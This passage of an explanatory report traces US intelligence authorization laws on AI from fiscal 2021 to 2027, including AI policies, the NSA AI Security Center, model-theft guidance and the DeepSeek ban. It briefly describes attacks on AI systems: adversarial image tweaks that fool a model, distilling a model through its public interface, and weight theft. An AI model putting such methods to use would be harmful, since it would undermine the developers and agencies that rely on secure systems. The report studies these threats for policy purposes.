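The committee put some of STAR's ideas directly into its fiscal 2021 bill. The bill would have commissioned an outside study of open-source intelligence, given the DNI's science director more authority, and let the CIA form partnerships with universities as the military agencies already could. The committee issued its report on the bill on 30 October 2020, according to FAS's *2020 Congressional Reports*. In the fiscal 2022 act, Congress asked for a plan to build an "AI digital ecosystem", as GovCon Wire's *Key Intelligence Agencies Bolster National Security Through AI, ML* noted.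 The phrase refers to the shared data, tools and computing that AI applications need.

Section 6702 of the fiscal 2023 act, which became law on 23 December 2022, went further. The text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*, requires the DNI to set policies and standards for how the agencies buy, develop and use AI, in order "to accelerate and increase the adoption of artificial intelligence capabilities". The policies must be consistent with the DNI's ethics principles, and the DNI must advise agencies on how to budget for AI. Each agency head must put a senior official in charge of AI, and these officials must meet regularly. This was close to the coordination the committee had recommended in its China report.

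The original section had no deadline. Congress added one in the fiscal 2024 act, through section 7513, which gave the DNI until 22 December 2024. It also listed what the policies had to cover, and the amended text is in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*:

- a common vocabulary for AI
- minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including when to monitor, retrain or retire them and when to test them against attack
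- ways to track which other systems a change to a model would affect
- minimum documentation for AI that agencies buy
- standards for documenting synthetic or altered training data
- guidance on adapting models that someone else has trained

The last item became more important as agencies turned to commercial models, because a buyer may know little about how the developer trained them. The wording leaves the DNI much freedom. For instance, the guidelines may specify "the manner in which models should be audited, as necessary", which does not require anyone to do an audit. The DNI must review the policies every year.

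Section 6702 does not require the DNI to publish the policies, or an inspector general to check whether agencies follow them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the DNI met the deadline, which fell four weeks before a change of administration. The intelligence committees were better placed because section 6721 of the fiscal 2023 act required each agency's AI official to report on how the agency was using AI in collection, analysis and its internal work, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022).

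Other provisions of that act dealt with problems STAR had described. Before signing a software contract, the head of an agency must certify that the product can work with new technologies such as AI, and must explain any decision to buy an older version. The DNI can grant exemptions for security or operational reasons. According to DefenseScoop, Section 6722 required a study of whether the agencies should have their own technology incubator, modeled on the Air Force's. Section 6723 required a report on the agencies' need for scientists and engineers.

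It is hard to say which chamber deserves credit for section 6702. The two intelligence committees negotiated the whole fiscal 2023 text, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Fact Sheet on Fiscal Year 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act*, which named the adoption of new technology as one of its main themes. The history of the Intelligence Innovation Board is clearer, since STAR proposed it in 2020 and section 7506 of the fiscal 2024 act created a board with that name.

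| Act | Provision | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | Plan for an "AI digital ecosystem" | Unclear |
| Fiscal 2023 | Section 6702, AI policies and an official responsible for AI at each agency | Unclear; the two committees negotiated the text |
| Fiscal 2024 | Section 7513, deadline and required contents for the policies | Unclear |
| Fiscal 2024 | Section 7506, Intelligence Innovation Board | House subcommittee's proposal of 2020 |
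| Fiscal 2025 | Section 6504, AI Security Center | Senate bill |

### The AI Security Center

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023 inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, and did not need a law to do so. The AI Security Center works on protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and attack. By the time Congress acted, it had published unclassified security guidance, according to GeneOnline, a biotechnology news site that covered the bill.

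Section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 act, which became law on 23 December 2024, required the NSA's director to establish the Center within 90 days. The Center's two main jobs are to promote the secure use of AI among defense contractors and the people who run national security computer systems, and to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence". The law uses that term for attempts to learn how an AI system behaves, or how to manipulate it, in order to undermine it or a connected system. An attacker might, for example, look for small changes to a photograph that make a program overlook a tank. The wording is in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*.

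The Center was already doing this kind of work, so the law mainly made it harder to close. The director could previously have closed it at any time, but now must wait until at least 23 December 2027 and send the intelligence committees a report justifying the closure at least six months before closing it. The section does not set a budget or staffing level.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had wanted the Center to do more. Its version, in ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have had the Center run a subsidized test bed where academic and private researchers could study the security of AI systems, including companies' proprietary models with the companies' consent. The NSA could have restricted publication only to protect classified or proprietary information. The Center would also have worked with the AI Safety Institute at the National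 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Negotiators removed the test bed and the link to NIST.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) describes three other AI sections of the Senate bill that also did not appear under their own headings in the law. Section 504 called for procedures to share information about threats to and from AI systems. Section 510 would have had NIST add AI flaws to its national database of software vulnerabilities and set up another database where companies could voluntarily report security and safety incidents. Section 511 would have banned tampering with the technical marks that show where media came from or whether someone has altered it, with civil penalties. This would have let Congress act directly against some deepfakes. Sections 510 and 511 reached well beyond the intelligence agencies, which may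 have made them harder to pass in an intelligence bill.

The House committee's own fiscal 2025 bill had no section with AI in its title, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). This is strong evidence that the AI Security Center provision came from the Senate. The committee could still have addressed AI in its classified annex.

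Mike Turner, by then the chairman, and Himes presented the bill together after the committee approved it unanimously. Their statement warned about Chinese and Russian nuclear programs and space weapons. Its list of priorities included satellites and whistleblowers but not AI, in contrast with Himes's emphasis on AI in 2020. Although it is only one statement, it suggests that AI was not a leading public priority for Turner that year.

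Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) judged that the final act contained no major reforms. The act did continue two of STAR's projects. Section 6506 expanded staff exchanges between the agencies and private companies. Section 6301 changed the conflict-of-interest rules for the Intelligence Innovation Board so that nobody can waive an active conflict for its chair, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Both sections had counterparts in the Senate bill, but neither subject appears in the House bill's contents list.

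## Model security, agency use and new threats, 2025 and 2026

The committee's fiscal 2025 bill had no section on AI, but its fiscal 2026 bill had several. By then the intelligence agencies' public warnings had also changed. In the 2024 annual threat assessment, they wrote that AI was spreading faster than governments and companies could set rules for it, and that Russia was using it to make deepfakes. A year later they emphasized China more, which they thought almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also described large-scale Chinese theft of companies' intellectual property.

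Agency heads presented the 2025 assessment to the committee on 26 March 2025. Members spent much of the hearing on a Signal group chat in which senior officials had discussed air strikes in Yemen.

### Protecting AI from theft

Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act, as Congress passed it, gives the NSA's AI Security Center the new job of writing guidance on defending AI technology against theft by foreign states. The NSA's director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, focusing on cybersecurity and on problems specific to AI. The director must also identify parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a foreign state with access to them advance its own AI or tamper with other countries' systems. AI developers may help with the guidance, and the NSA may provide computing power for the work, but no company has to take part or follow the advice.

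The House committee's bill was more ambitious. Section 411, as Congress printed it in November 2025, would have had the Center write an "AI Security Playbook" covering AI whose theft the NSA's director considered a grave threat to national security. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as cyberattacks, persuasion, biological and nuclear matters, and improving AI itself.

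The bill also defined theft broadly, to include the unauthorized copying of model weights, designs and "core algorithmic insights", whether by a hacker, an employee or someone exploiting a model's public interface. A rival can use a public interface to send a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, without breaking into the developer's computers.

In the playbook's most unusual part, the NSA would have had to identify which levels of security, if any, would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, including how to vet the staff and protect the weights. The bill specified that this analysis did not authorize any regulation.

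To prepare the playbook, NSA staff would have interviewed experts, visited AI facilities and reviewed the companies' safety frameworks. They would also have worked with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect models from foreign states. The committee probably meant RAND, since RAND published a study on securing model weights in 2024.

Negotiators kept the basic task but dropped the analysis of government involvement and all deadlines. The House bill would have required the NSA to send the intelligence committees a first report after 180 days and a final one after a year, with a version for the public. The law requires the director to publish the guidance but lets the director choose who receives it and whether to classify it, so the public may never see all of it.

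The law is broader than the House bill in that it covers sabotage as well as theft and does not limit the guidance to the most dangerous systems. But it deals only with foreign states, while the House bill included any thief with enough resources.

On 21 July 2026, the committee held a hearing on spying against AI laboratories and on chip exports. The witnesses included Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden's White House on AI, and H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term.

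### How the agencies buy and test AI

Section 6602 gives each agency's official in charge of AI the title of chief AI officer. To help stop agencies from paying separately for the same thing, it also gives the intelligence community's chief information officer until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little modification. Each chief AI officer must then adopt a policy to promote sharing the code, models and model weights, as far as that is practical and does not expose intelligence sources.

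The chief information officer must also draft model contract terms for the agencies to consider. The terms should clarify who holds the rights to data, make agencies less dependent on proprietary technology, and favor products that work with other vendors' products. If an agency relies on one supplier's closed system, switching may be expensive when a better model appears, as often happens in AI.

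Section 6602 requires each agency to track and evaluate how its AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the two intelligence committees said agencies should at least record where a system's training data came from, when that information is readily available, and keep testing the system in real-world conditions. The committees also wanted agencies to set conditions for retraining or retiring a system, and to monitor whether a product does its job after they buy it.

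In the same statement, the committees urged agencies to evaluate training data and model weights before choosing a system. They also wanted agencies to avoid public models containing information about Americans that the vendor obtained unlawfully. These passages are softer than most of the document because they only express a view, while elsewhere the committees "direct" officials to act. Agencies may find the advice hard to follow, since developers of closed models seldom give customers the weights or a full account of the training data.

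Section 6603 covers public models that agencies run on classified systems. The DNI must apply to these models, "to the greatest extent possible", the AI policies that Congress first required in the fiscal 2023 act. The DNI's office must also set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as translating text and recognizing objects. It must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they buy it.

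To guard against political pressure on vendors, Congress specified that nothing in the new requirements authorizes an intelligence officer to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". Without that clause, an official could perhaps have used the fairness standard to demand changes to a model's political answers. The clause prevents officials from citing these requirements as their authority for such demands, but does not forbid them to rely on some other power.

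The House committee had put more weight on speed. Section 408 of its bill would have given the President 180 days to issue common policies on training AI with classified information. The policies would have had to maximize the amount of data that agencies could use, including the most sensitive kinds. A model can reveal its training data in its answers, so a user might learn secrets they aren't cleared to see. The bill left that problem to the President, requiring only that the policies protect the information from unauthorized use.

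Section 409 dealt with the security review that a system must pass before an agency can run it. It would have given the DNI 90 days to issue guidance on giving AI priority in these reviews, and required each agency to notify the intelligence committees whenever a review took more than 60 days. Neither section's requirements appear in sections 6601 to 6604 of the law.

### DeepSeek, deadlines and compliance

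Under section 6604, the DNI must issue standards that require the removal of DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. The standards must allow exceptions for research and national security purposes, with measures to reduce the risk, so an analyst studying Chinese AI could still use DeepSeek.

The ban covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service. DeepSeek also releases model weights, which anyone can download and run without connecting to the company's servers. The law does not make clear whether an agency is using the application if it runs the weights this way or buys an American product built on them. The House bill had the same gap, though it specified successors from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and would have placed the ban in the National Security Act.

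Section 6621 requires the DNI and the heads of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to measure how successfully they adopt new technology. Each must use a single set of measures across its own organization, but the sets can differ, so the committee may not be able to compare one agency with another. The House bill would have required the measures to cover safety and security, effectiveness, and the risk to an agency's missions. Negotiators removed that list, which leaves agencies freer to choose measures that make them look good.

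| Section | Duty | Deadline | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6601 | NSA guidance against theft | None | NSA must publish it, but may classify it |
| 6602 | Identify reusable AI systems | 18 December 2026 | None |
| 6602 | Contract terms and performance tracking | None | None |
| 6603 | Testing standards | None | None |
| 6604 | Standards for removing DeepSeek | 16 February 2026 | None |
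| 6621 | Measures of technology adoption | 14 September 2026 | Briefing to the intelligence and appropriations committees by 18 December 2026 |

The public can therefore do little to check whether the agencies comply. The committees will learn more, especially from the December briefings, but agencies do not always do what the law requires. In the explanatory statement, the two committees complained that the DNI and the Defense Department had never set up the working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine that the fiscal 2025 act required, and had been unresponsive to repeated questions from Congress about it.

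### The House bill for fiscal 2027

Chairman Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, introduced H.R. 9624, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 9 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). The committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote in a closed session on 20 July.

Crawford said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race", in the House Intelligence Committee's announcement that day. In his statement on the fiscal 2026 bill, he had put counterintelligence first. His 2026 statement also emphasized oversight, arguing that the committee had a heightened duty to question the agencies because they work in secret. The committee's summary lists these main AI measures:

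- more money for access to frontier models, for both intelligence and cyber missions
- a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community
- a permanent place in law and a wider role for the AI Security Center
- stronger requirements to share information about AI threats and safety

The only public figure for putting the secret funding increase in context is the government's request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2027. The program covers most non-military intelligence spending. The total does not show how much the agencies spend on AI now or how much more the committee wants them to spend.

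The new chief AI officer would work in the DNI's office, advise the DNI and lead the strategy for adopting AI across the agencies. Avril Haines appointed someone to such a post when she was DNI, but no law created it, and it was unclear in July 2026 whether anyone still held it, according to Federal News Network. The fiscal 2026 act already assigns work to the intelligence community's chief AI officer. Section 6603 lets the DNI give the testing standards to another official, but it names only the chief AI officer for the standards on secure testing environments. If the post is empty, nobody is clearly responsible for those standards. The House bill would make the post permanent, but the DNI would still have to fill it.

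It is less clear from the summary what "codify" means for the AI Security Center, which already exists in law. It may mean removing the NSA director's option to close the Center after three years. The summary also does not specify who would have to share information about AI threats. The requirement could cover sharing among agencies, or between the government and AI companies in either direction.

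At the markup, Jim Himes of Connecticut, the ranking member, won adoption of an amendment that would require the agencies to publish an unclassified assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the 2026 midterms, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. The bill had not become law by the November election, so the assessment could now only be retrospective. It could still give the public an official account of any foreign use of deepfakes, which the notices Congress required in 2019 do not provide.

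The committee adopted two other Democratic amendments on elections. One, from Jason Crow of Colorado, would withhold part of the DNI's funding until Congress receives overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections. The other, from Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania, would protect analysts from retaliation for work on foreign influence in US elections. Crow's amendment shows that the committee can threaten an agency's budget when it ignores a reporting deadline, which puts more pressure on the agency than another letter would.

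### The Senate's version

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own fiscal 2027 bill, S. 4615, in May by 14 votes to 3, according to Legis1 (2026). The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains the bill's eleven sections on AI.

The senators also want the AI Security Center to do more, and their plan is more specific than the House committee's. Under a three-year pilot program, the Center would share intelligence about threats with companies that develop frontier models. It would also run a test bed where outside researchers could test models before release. Negotiators removed a similar test bed from the fiscal 2025 act.

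Much of the Senate bill concerns the risks of the agencies' own AI, especially in war. The DNI would have to review how the agencies use AI to help select targets for lethal attacks, and issue policies to reduce the risks. Another section would require labels on any AI output that informs such targeting. Officers could then see that a program rather than a human analyst had produced the information, but not whether it was correct.

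The senators also want rules for AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own. The community's chief AI officer would review whether the agencies adequately control what information these systems can reach. An agent with broad access could gather secrets from many files much faster than a person. The DNI would then issue guidance on using agents and have to report novel uses of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deployed them.

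In two research projects, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity would study how the agencies' use of AI could unintentionally escalate a conflict, and what might happen when an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones.

Other sections would restrict the technology that agencies buy or that companies export:

- The DeepSeek rules would extend to products and services from any Chinese entity on three US government blacklists, so Congress would not need a new ban for each company.
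- The agencies could not use AI systems known to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of adults without their consent, unless the agency added safeguards or the provider fixed the problem.
- The DNI would have to analyze the risks of an export license for AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted it.

The export provision could delay sales by three months and would give the intelligence committees more influence over a subject that other committees handle. That may make it one of the harder provisions to pass.

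The two bills also differ on the DNI's office. The House bill would add a chief AI officer, while the Senate bill would abolish the intelligence community's chief data officer and its Innovation Unit. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would authorize $568 million for the public part of the DNI's management account, about 16% less than the year before. The senators nevertheless assume that the office will have a chief AI officer, since their bill assigns that officer the review of AI agents. The two chambers should therefore agree on the post fairly easily, but the officer might have fewer staff for a growing list of duties.

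### Status in December 2026

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records no House vote on H.R. 9624 after the committee approved it. Its likely route into law is again the NDAA. The full House had passed its fiscal 2027 NDAA by mid-October, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

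If lawmakers do not pass an intelligence act before the new Congress convenes in January, both bills will expire, and the committee will have to start again under Himes.
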